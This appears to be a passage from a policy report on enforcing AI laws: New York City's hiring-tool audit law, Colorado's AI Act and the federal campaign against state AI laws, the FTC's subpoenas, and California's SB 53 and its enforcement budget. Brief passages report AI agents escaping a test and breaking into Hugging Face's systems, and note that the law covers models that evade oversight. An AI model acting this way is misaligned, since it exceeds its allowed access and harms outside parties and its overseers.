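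Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers to check for anything the students had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but nobody outside could check. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an article on the findings, also says that companies essentially decide for themselves whether they are covered. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* adds some evidence that the wording mattered. An adviser told the publication that several clients had put their audits aside after the 2023 rule changed the definition, saying that humans were sufficiently involved in their decisions.

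The audits that employers published were suspiciously favourable. US regulators have long treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were below that threshold. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, would fall short of it. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

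An employer can have a financial reason to hide an unfavourable audit, because publishing it could give a federal regulator or a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination case. Such a case could cost far more than the city's fines. The saving from a breach, S in the deterrence condition, therefore includes the cost of the lawsuits an employer hopes to avoid as well as the auditor's fee. For an employer with a biased tool, the avoided lawsuits could be the larger part of that saving.

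The law changed some employers' behaviour. One company told the researchers that, to comply with the law, it didn't use its hiring tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. The students' count misses this effect because an employer that gives up its tool posts no audit. Whether avoiding the tools helped applicants is unclear, since the people who replace the software can discriminate too.

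### The state audits the enforcer

The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and, in a report published in December 2025, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test calls and repeated one of its compliance reviews, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper is a law firm, and Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, advises employers on bias audits, so both have a commercial reason to stress the risk of enforcement, but their accounts of the findings agree.

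In its compliance review, the department looked at 32 companies with published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and all 32 companies came from those lists. An employer that had posted nothing would not have appeared on them, so the department was inspecting only employers that had at least tried to comply in public.

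The auditors also tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

This undermines one of the department's arguments. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council in June 2025 that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. The low number could mean that employers were complying, but it could equally mean that applicants didn't know what to complain about or that the helpline sent them elsewhere. The auditors found that the department had never looked into why the number was low.

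According to *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the council passed the law near the end of Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration, which gave the department no new resources to enforce it. The work required technical inspections, but the department had no technical inspectors. Mayuga said that the department was not an expert in either AI or discrimination and took an "education-first approach".

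In its reply to the auditors, the department said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Lack of money plausibly explains only part of why there were so few investigations. The department had not used the enforcement workbook it had written for these cases, and it had not consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. Both steps would have taken some staff time, but neither required hiring a team of engineers.

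The department accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and record complaints properly, monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, so its enforcement would still depend largely on complaints. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found, though it said it might review some.

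### How a breach stays hidden

The law is fairly definite about what the audit requires, but it is less clear which employers must do one. That depends on how much weight an employer gives the software's output, which only the employer knows. An employer can also avoid the requirement by giving the output less weight, and it doesn't need anyone's permission to do so. This may be a good result if human judgement then counts for more, but not if the employer changes only its written procedure and the human review exists just on paper.

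No register shows which employers use covered tools, and employers post audits on their own websites rather than in a central collection. The department therefore can't compare the employers that should have posted an audit with those that did.

That leaves complaints from applicants, who can't see the software or how much weight the employer gives it. The notice is supposed to tell them that a tool exists, so an employer that breaks the law by not sending one also makes a complaint less likely. Applicants usually know only that they were rejected, which is too little information for even a well-run helpline to do much.

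The Comptroller's results allow a rough estimate of the deterrent. A quarter of the test calls reached the department, and it found one problem where the auditors found at least 17. If both rates applied to ordinary breaches, the department would recognise about 1.5 percent of those reported by phone. Even if it imposed the theoretical maximum of $547,500 for a year's violations, the expected fine for a reported breach would be only about $8,000.

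The true figure could well be higher, because people can also complain online and a missing audit is easier to spot than a flawed one. It could be lower, because the calculation assumes that somebody complains. Either way, a larger fine alone would do little. Tripling the maximum would raise the expected fine in this example to about $24,000, which is still small compared with the cost of a discrimination case.

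Wright and colleagues thought that the department had no power to look for breaches on its own initiative. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that it had this power but rarely used it. The wording of the law favours the auditors' reading, since it lets the city's lawyers bring an action to correct a violation and does not require a complaint first.

Letting companies judge whether a law covers them may do less damage in some other AI laws. New York State's law on frontier developers applies to a few very large companies, which an enforcer can identify without waiting for a public complaint. But when a duty is triggered by a developer's own test results, as Anthropic's safeguards were, the developer judges whether the duty applies, much as employers do under the city's law.

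### New leadership and an unsteady budget

The department's budget has been uncertain since the audit. Zohran Mamdani promised to double it when he campaigned for mayor. Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani's Regulatory War on Delivery Apps Under Threat Amid Budget Crunch* (2026) reported in March that his preliminary budget would instead cut it from $81.7 million to $74.7 million. A deputy commissioner testified that the department was taking six months to begin investigating complaints. Sam Levine, the new commissioner, said it would need 34 more employees just to enforce a new law protecting delivery workers from losing access to their apps.

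According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, Mamdani had expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities by November. A new Research and Analytics Division would help with investigations that depend on data. Levine had previously run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The firm advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. But the department was also pursuing personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so Local Law 144 is only one of the demands on the new investigators' time.

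Before Levine took over, the department refused to look for unreported violations, but he may reverse that decision. In autumn 2026 he set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study could show how common the tools are, but the department would still need to know which employers use them and how. A cheap remedy would be to require every large employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool and, if it claims an exemption, how much weight it gives the output. Investigators could then check a sample of the declarations without waiting for an applicant to complain.

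## Colorado's AI Act and the federal campaign against state AI laws

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. It covered loans, housing, schooling and health care as well as jobs, and it required much more than the audit and notice that New York City's law required of employers. No company ever had to obey Colorado's law, because the legislature postponed its duties in 2025 and replaced them with narrower ones in May 2026, less than seven weeks before they were due to begin.

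### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, which made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions that significantly affected someone's access to education, work, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The act put duties on developers, who built or substantially modified these systems, and on deployers, who used them.

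Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. Developers had to tell deployers how they had tested a system for bias. A developer that found its system had probably caused discrimination had to tell the state's Attorney General within 90 days. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and explain unfavourable decisions to the people affected.

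The act made the vague standard of "reasonable care" more definite. If a company had met the act's specific requirements and the Attorney General's rules, a court would have presumed that it had used reasonable care unless the Attorney General proved otherwise. Edelman's research on employers suggests a weakness in this approach. A company with the right documents would have started any case with an advantage, even if its software treated people unfairly.

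Cahill (2026) reports in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* that only the Attorney General could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Colorado Legislative Council Staff, in their *Final Fiscal Note* (2024), also listed local district attorneys as enforcers but expected the Attorney General to handle most cases.

### A delay that saved the state nothing

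Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024 but expressed "reservations" about its effect on innovation, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). Its duties were to start on 1 February 2026. On 5 May 2025, a Senate committee shelved a bill to amend the act, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2025).

That August, Polis called lawmakers back for a special session, mainly to close a $750 million state budget gap caused by federal tax changes. He also asked them to take up the AI law, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. Wilson reports in *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law* that negotiations over the law's content broke down. On 26 August the legislature delayed its start to 30 June 2026.

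The act created a budget problem for the state because its agencies use software to make decisions about people and would have had to comply. The state's budget director estimated the cost at $2.5 million to $5 million a year, and Polis estimated up to $6 million, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*. The courts had asked for about $674,000 and 7.6 full-time staff in the first year, mostly for probation services. They later received half a full-time position to deal with a case management system that gives people on probation a risk score.

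But these costs were tiny beside the $750 million budget gap. Even $6 million a year is 0.8 percent of it, and five months at that rate is $2.5 million. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) put the delay's effect on state spending at $0, because the analysts assumed that agencies' existing budgets already covered the work. Postponing the act therefore freed no money to close the gap. The analysts' assumption may have been too optimistic, since no agency apart from the courts had received dedicated money, so the $0 estimate doesn't prove that compliance would have been cheap.

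Business opposition better explains the delay. Byte Back (2025), a law firm's blog, wrote that the delay followed "significant resistance from the technology and business communities". Local governments also worried about the cost of compliance, as MeriTalk reported, although they had no AI products to protect. The budget crisis brought lawmakers back to Denver in August and gave opponents of the act an early chance to delay it.

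### Two-fifths of a lawyer

The debate over money focused on what it would cost the state to comply with the act and hardly touched on the cost of enforcing it. In 2024 the legislature's analysts expected the Attorney General's office to handle complaints within its existing budget. They assumed that developers and deployers would comply and that few cases would reach the courts.

The 2026 replacement came with some money, but less than analysts first proposed. In early May they put the appropriation at $100,403, for 0.8 of a full-time post. They cut it to $46,190 and 0.4 of a post after receiving new information from the Attorney General's department, according to the Colorado Joint Budget Committee's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026). Overheads brought the total to $56,286, which pays for part of an assistant attorney general's time for one year to consult interested parties and write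 rules.

After that, the extra funding ends. In the *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026), Colorado Legislative Council Staff expect the department to rank AI complaints alongside its other deceptive-practice complaints and investigate those it can afford to. New York City similarly gave its consumer department a new law to enforce without giving it inspectors.

A state that assumes companies will comply also funds few investigators, which makes violations more attractive. If the Attorney General did win a case, a court that counted each rejected applicant as a separate violation could still impose a penalty of up to $20 million for 1,000 applicants.

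### The duties before and after

Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It repealed the earlier act's duties and created new ones for "automated decision-making technology", software that processes personal data to help make a decision about someone. Robert Rodriguez was the lead Senate sponsor of both acts.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
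|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision | software whose output materially influences an important decision |
| Discrimination | developers and deployers must use reasonable care to prevent it | no new duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management programme | deployers must run one | none |
| Impact assessment | deployers must complete one yearly and after major changes | none |
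| Developer's documents for deployers | uses, limits, training data, bias testing | uses, limits, training data, instructions |
| Developer's public statement on risks | required | none |
| Report of discrimination to Attorney General | developer must send one within 90 days | none |
| Notice that software is in use | deployer must notify the person before the decision | deployer must give notice, but a prominent public one is enough |
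| After an unfavourable decision | deployer must give the main reasons | deployer must describe the software's role within 30 days |
| Wrong personal data | person can correct it | person can correct it |
| Human review | on appeal, if technically feasible | on request, if "commercially reasonable" |
| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation | $20,000 per violation |
| Start | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

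The duties that were removed mostly covered work inside the company, such as looking for discrimination and recording what it found, while those that remain mostly require giving information to the person affected. The change lowers companies' costs but also removes evidence that an enforcer could have used. The 2024 act required a developer that discovered discrimination to report itself to the Attorney General, who now has to learn about it some other way.

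The privacy group EPIC writes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new law repeals "significant portions" of the old one. That is fair, but some of the remaining duties are easier to enforce than "reasonable care" would have been. One is the duty to send an explanation within 30 days, because compliance is a question of fact. Rejected applicants who receive an explanation also learn that software played a part, which few applicants in New York City find out.

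The new law also covers more employers than New York City's. It applies if the software's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. An employer that avoided the city's law by cutting its software's weight to 40 percent would almost certainly still have to comply in Colorado.

The 2026 act also changes how liability is divided in private lawsuits, and this may do more than the Attorney General can. People can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and the act requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer. It also voids contract terms that make one of them cover liability for the other's discrimination, so a software company with a strong bargaining position can't pass its liability on to its customers. These lawsuits don't depend on the Attorney General's budget, but plaintiffs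 still have to prove discrimination, and without impact assessments they will have fewer documents to prove it with.

If the Attorney General thinks a company can fix a violation, the new law also requires him to notify the company and wait 60 days before going to court. He can skip this step if he can show that the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For a first breach, a company could save money by not complying until the notice arrives and then comply without paying a penalty, so the expected fine in the deterrence condition would be close to zero.

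This grace period expires on 1 January 2030, along with the rest of its subsection. The same subsection requires the Attorney General to tell the legislature each year, from January 2028, how many cases he has filed and how many grace periods he has offered, which would show whether anyone is enforcing the law. Lawmakers will get two of these reports unless they renew the subsection.

### Pressure from Washington

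While Colorado was arguing over its act, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them. The Senate's version would instead have required states to suspend their AI laws to receive part of a new $500 million fund. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The rest of the bill became law, and its tax changes caused the budget shortfall that brought Colorado's legislature back in August.

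Supporters tried again that winter with the annual defence bill and failed. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. Federal agencies were to look for grants they could withhold from states with such laws. Jacobs reports in *xAI sues Colorado over AI law* that the order singled out Colorado's act, warning that the act might force AI models to "produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

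The act's definition covered only *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so the act did not require equal results for every group. The order's concern still has some basis, because companies often can't tell in advance which differences a court will find unlawful, and a cautious company might adjust its software too far.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make the law expensive to keep. This order's main means of doing so was broadband funding. In 2021 Congress set aside $42.45 billion to extend internet access, chiefly in rural areas. The states' building plans needed only about half of it, leaving roughly $21 billion. The order directed the Commerce Department to deny this leftover money to states with onerous AI laws, as far as federal law allowed.

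Colorado's original allotment was about $826 million. Suppose that about half, $400 million, was left over, and that the state saw only a 5 percent chance of losing it because of its AI law. The expected loss would be $20 million, more than three times Polis's highest estimate of the act's annual cost to the state. This calculation mirrors Becker's, with the state in the offender's position. The threat can work even if the federal government withholds no money, provided that legislators take it seriously when they write the budget.

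The legal basis for the threat is weak. *South Dakota v. Dole*, a 1987 Supreme Court decision, requires Congress to state the conditions on federal grants clearly and to relate them to the grants' purpose. Congress attached no AI condition to the broadband money in 2021, and the Senate rejected a similar idea almost unanimously in 2025. A state that sued might well win. But it would have to plan its spending while it waited for the ruling, and a governor with a $750 million budget shortfall may not want to take the risk.

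It is unclear whether the broadband money changed any votes in Colorado. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal to worries about overregulation, reflected in the federal campaign and in the EU's decision to delay parts of its AI Act. National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) says pressure from the Trump administration partly drove the effort to replace the act.

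But Colorado's own leaders had wanted changes long before the order. Polis voiced doubts on the day he signed the act. In 2025 five other leading Democrats successfully pressed the legislature for a delay, according to KUNC. One of them was Phil Weiser, the Attorney General responsible for enforcing the act. Federal pressure probably strengthened a retreat that was already under way.

### The lawsuits

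Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has sued two states over their AI laws. At the end of December 2025 it challenged a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that the law unconstitutionally forced it to give away trade secrets and compelled it to speak. On 9 April 2026 it sued Colorado.

According to Cahill, xAI made four claims against the act in the Colorado case. It argued that the act violated free speech by making the company alter Grok's answers and publish statements about bias. It also argued that Colorado was regulating work done in other states, that key terms were too vague, and that the act treated people unequally because it exempted efforts to increase diversity.

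Some of these claims look stronger than others. xAI said the act left "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination" undefined, but the act defined both at length. The act also exempted chatbots whose terms of use banned discriminatory or harmful content, unless they played a substantial part in an important decision about someone, so xAI could perhaps have kept Grok outside most of the act. The free-speech claim against compulsory statements is more serious, because courts sometimes strike down laws that make companies publish information. It also threatens the widest range of laws, since requiring a company to publish a safety framework is compelling speech too.

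On 24 April the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. According to National Law Review, this was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the December order. Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement.

The judge issued the order at the joint request of xAI and Weiser, without deciding whether the act was constitutional. According to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026), xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask the court to block the act. Weiser may not enforce the act, or even investigate violations, until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

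Legislators introduced the replacement bill on 1 May, four days after the order, and passed it in under two weeks. The lawsuit may have hurried them, but it didn't produce the new design, because a working group convened by Polis had published a similar proposal on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued. That proposal had the same start date and a longer grace period of 90 days.

The suspension of enforcement carried over to the new law. The legislature's analysts read the court order as covering any legislation that amended the 2024 act, and in October Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended. The Attorney General had scheduled a hearing on his proposed rules for 26 October and must adopt them by 1 January 2027.

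If he adopts them on the last permitted day, xAI has until 29 January to file its request. Even if the court ruled for Colorado that same day, enforcement couldn't start before 12 February. A company entitled to the 60-day grace period would then be safe from a lawsuit until the middle of April. In practice, the court would take longer, so the duties will probably be in effect for months before anyone can enforce them, and xAI will benefit from that delay whatever the court eventually decides.

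### One national rule or fifty

The case for a single national rule is strongest for companies that build one model and sell it everywhere. If every state writes its own requirements, they have to follow the strictest or maintain different versions. Colorado's legislature then affects people in Texas who never voted for it. xAI made this argument when it complained of "onerous, nationwide requirements". Large companies can afford lawyers to track dozens of laws, but small ones often can't, so differing state laws may also protect the biggest firms from competition.

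States reply that there is no national rule to replace theirs. In May 2025 forty attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to reject the ten-year ban, which would have removed state protections without adding federal ones. States have also long regulated employment, insurance and housing, and a Denver landlord's rejection of a tenant is a local matter even if the software came from California. In 2023 the Supreme Court gave states some support by rejecting a challenge to California's rules on pork from confined pigs, even though most of the pork came from other states.

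Both sides have a point, because they are mostly talking about different duties. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities is the same job in every state, so one federal standard would avoid duplication. Explaining to someone in Colorado why a computer rejected her loan application doesn't impose the same nationwide burden. The bigger problem with the federal campaign is that the 2025 ban and the executive order would have weakened state duties before Congress had created any federal ones. Jacobs noted that by April 2026 Congress had neither agreed to bar states from regulating AI nor set a national standard.

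### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The federal government can still use older laws against AI companies. In summer 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation into AI developers. In October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as an FTC spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC reportedly also plans to question senior executives under oath.

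The investigation is based on the FTC's power to sue over unfair or deceptive business practices. Deception means misleading consumers about something that matters to them. Some voluntary promises, such as an advertised safeguard, are therefore partly enforceable, but only if consumers would rely on them, which would be hard to show for OpenAI's pledge of computing power to a research team.

The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The agency has used this authority against companies that failed to take reasonable care of customers' data. It could argue that letting an agent escape from a test is similarly careless. But it would have to show that the escape hurt consumers or probably would, and the best-known victim of the July incident was another AI company. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson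 has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests go on to hack someone.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It normally obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. A settlement with OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore turn a promise about testing into a legal duty backed by penalties. But the FTC was still gathering evidence in October, and it is in an awkward position. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* points out that Ferguson also sits on the White House's new AI task force, which seems more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulating it. The December executive order also asked the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state AI laws.

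States are also using older laws. The day before the subpoenas became public, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had violated consumer protection laws. These laws apply to every business, so they are harder to attack as AI regulation.

The subpoenas could also help with detecting violations, which was the weakest part of enforcement in New York City and may be in Colorado. OpenAI was free to decline when Representative Casar asked for its incident logs, but if it refuses an FTC subpoena, the agency can ask a federal judge to order the company to hand them over.

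## California's frontier AI law: the duties, the money and the first tests

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026 and, unlike Colorado's act, has bound companies ever since. Two public events have already tested it. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a model in breach of its own safety framework, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In November the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in, but under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. No action to collect SB 53's own penalty has become public.

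### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to a developer as soon as it starts training a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. The operation count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

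Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

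| Duty | Who must do it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | large developers | at all times, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish a transparency report | all frontier developers | by the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services | all frontier developers | within 15 days of discovering it |
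| Warn a suitable authority, such as the police, of imminent danger to life | all frontier developers | within 24 hours |
| Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | large developers | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company | large developers | at all times |

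In the framework, the developer has to explain how it sets its danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. The framework also has to cover the risk that a model evades human oversight inside the company. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which tests the developer must run.

An earlier draft would have required more of large developers, according to the official summaries reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). They would have had to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final law requires them to describe how they approach the listed subjects, which they can do in general language. Under the earlier draft, they would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own protocols. Legislators took up outside auditing separately,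 in SB 813 and AB 1405.

The transparency report covers basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

The law protects whistleblowers only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop these employees from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law, or punish them for doing so. An employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees. An engineer on another team who learns of a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

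A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, misleads the public about its risks or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but no matching penalty. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, so if his office is short of staff, no local prosecutor can bring the case instead. The law also stops cities and counties from passing their own rules on the subject.

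### A standard the developer writes itself

SB 53's main advance is to let the state fine large developers that break their own rules. But developers still choose those rules, and can tighten, loosen or delete them at any time. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve either document, and the law sets no standard for the justification. SB 53 therefore resembles the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, except that no public body ratifies the rules.

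Legislators had a reasonable motive for leaving the details to companies. Tests of AI models soon go out of date, as Anthropic found when its models began to pass most of its quick biology tests. If the statute had named those tests, companies might still be paying to run tests that are no longer informative. Legislators would also have had to judge technical questions on which they had little expertise.

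However, developers have 30 days to publish a change, and during that time the published framework may differ from the one they follow. Suppose a developer's framework requires a four-week test before each release. On 1 March its managers cut the test to one week, and on 9 March they release the model. On 31 March, within the deadline, they publish the new framework with a paragraph saying that the longer test added little. Whether the release was lawful depends on which framework applied on 9 March, the published one or the one the managers had adopted. Bonta could argue for the published version, and the company could reply that the law gave it 30 days. The legislature could settle the question by requiring developers to publish a change before it takes effect.

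The weaker framework must still cover every subject on the law's list, and the company can't mislead people about whether it follows the framework. Changing a rule also doesn't excuse earlier breaches of it. But these limits don't stop a company from replacing a demanding rule with an easy one.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the language implying a pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. That promise was probably not part of the framework that SB 53 required the company to follow. Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to meet the California law, and it kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy.

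Even if the promise had been in the legal framework, Anthropic could have removed it lawfully, because it published the new policy with its reasons and SB 53 requires nothing more. The revision therefore shows how a company could loosen its legal duty, though Anthropic probably wasn't doing so here.

Having two documents also gives a company a less visible way to limit its duties, by keeping its ambitious promises in the voluntary policy and putting only what it is sure to achieve in the legal framework. A careful lawyer would recommend this, because the company can be penalized for breaking any firm promise in the legal framework. A developer can be fined for skipping a test if it wrote "we will run this test before every release", but not if it wrote "we may consider running this test".

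The law may therefore lead companies to write vaguer frameworks, which would score worse on the criteria Stelling and colleagues used to grade them. Public scrutiny encourages firmer commitments, since a framework full of "may" looks weak next to a rival's firmer one. Grading companies' legally required frameworks by the same criteria every year would show which pressure is stronger.

### What the state pays for enforcement

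The governor's budget for the year beginning in July 2026 proposed money for both agencies. The figures below come from the California State Assembly's *Hearing Agenda* (2026) and the California State Senate's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The last row is for a different AI law, AB 853, which requires companies to label AI-generated images, video and audio.

| Work | Posts | 2026–27 | Each later year | Paid from |
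|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice: enforcing SB 53 | 8 | $2,204,000 | $2,137,000 | General Fund |
| Office of Emergency Services: receiving reports under SB 53 | 2 | $618,000 | $618,000 | General Fund |
| Department of Justice: enforcing AB 853 | 4 | $1,210,000 | $1,176,000 | Unfair Competition Law Fund |

The legislature very probably enacted these sums. In late May the Senate agenda recommended approving all of them as budgeted, and the California State Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* did the same. Lawmakers passed their budget on 15 June and amended it at the end of the month after a deal with the governor. The California State Senate's *Agenda* (2026) lists 167 changes in that deal. None mentions the SB 53 posts, although a few cover unspecified technical adjustments.

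California has provided more funding for its law than Colorado, which paid for two-fifths of a post, and New York City, which gave its enforcer no extra funding. The two SB 53 items total $2.8 million, about $1 in every $89,000 that the state spends from its General Fund.

Eight posts are still few for this work. The Justice Department's staff have to review whistleblower complaints, write a yearly report on them and bring cases against some of the richest companies in the world. Bonta's complaint against OpenAI alone lists eight of his lawyers, as many as his department has posts for SB 53, and some of those posts may go to support staff.

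The department expects to spend $250,000 of the money on outside technical experts. It estimated that such experts charge $500 to $1,000 an hour or more for investigations of social media companies. At those rates, $250,000 buys 250 to 500 hours, or about six to twelve weeks of one person's full-time work. Reconstructing what hundreds of agents did over several days could use up the whole amount.

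Other work also competes for the department's lawyers. In the year to June 2025, the department spent about 92,000 hours and $20.4 million, or $221 an hour, on matters connected with the Trump administration, mostly lawsuits against it. At that rate, the SB 53 money left after paying the experts would buy about 8,500 hours a year, less than a tenth of the time spent on those matters.

The money also came late. The new budget year began six months after SB 53 took effect, and the first accusation against OpenAI came in the law's second month. Bonta had begun to prepare by November 2025, when he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

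### Taxes or penalties

The General Fund holds most of the state's tax revenue, and lawmakers divide it every year among schools, health care, prisons and other programs. When revenue falls, funding for lawyers who work on SB 53 competes with funding for nurses and teachers. In spring 2026 the state's Legislative Analyst warned that multiyear deficits left "no capacity for new ongoing commitments", in advice reproduced in the Assembly's agenda. The warning concerned gun regulation, but it applies equally to SB 53, whose funding is also ongoing and comes from the General Fund.

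The Unfair Competition Law Fund gets its money from civil penalties in cases the Attorney General wins under that law. Half of each penalty goes to the county where the court gave judgment, and the state's half goes into the fund. California law reserves the fund for enforcing consumer protection. Cutting the posts for AB 853 would therefore free little money for schools or hospitals, so lawmakers have less reason to cut them in a recession.

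The protection is only partial. Lawmakers still have to approve spending from the fund each year, and California has often borrowed from special funds in bad times. The state's across-the-board cuts in the governor's budget also applied to every fund, reducing agencies' running costs by up to 7.95 percent. The General Fund accounted for 76 percent of the savings, close to its share of about 72 percent of all state spending, so agencies that relied on other funds were hardly spared. A full cut of 7.95 percent would take about $170,000 a year from the Justice Department's SB 53 money, equal to roughly two-thirds of the budget for experts.

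A special fund can also run out of money. California's main fund for gun regulation gets its money from a charge on buyers, which the state raised from $19 to $31.19. By 2026 the fund was still heading for insolvency, and the governor proposed moving $8 million a year of its costs to the General Fund. Income from penalties is probably even less steady, because it depends on winning or settling large cases. The Unfair Competition Law Fund will also have to pay for new work on illegal online gambling, social media warnings and misleading offers to veterans.

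An enforcer that relies on penalties may also prefer cases that bring in large ones. A developer that files a vague safety framework might deserve attention long before anyone gets hurt, but the case would bring in little money. General Fund money avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which cases the enforcer brings. California could instead charge frontier developers a fee, which SB 53 does not do. The state already charges doctors and accountants, whose fees cover the entire $757 million budget of the department that licenses them.

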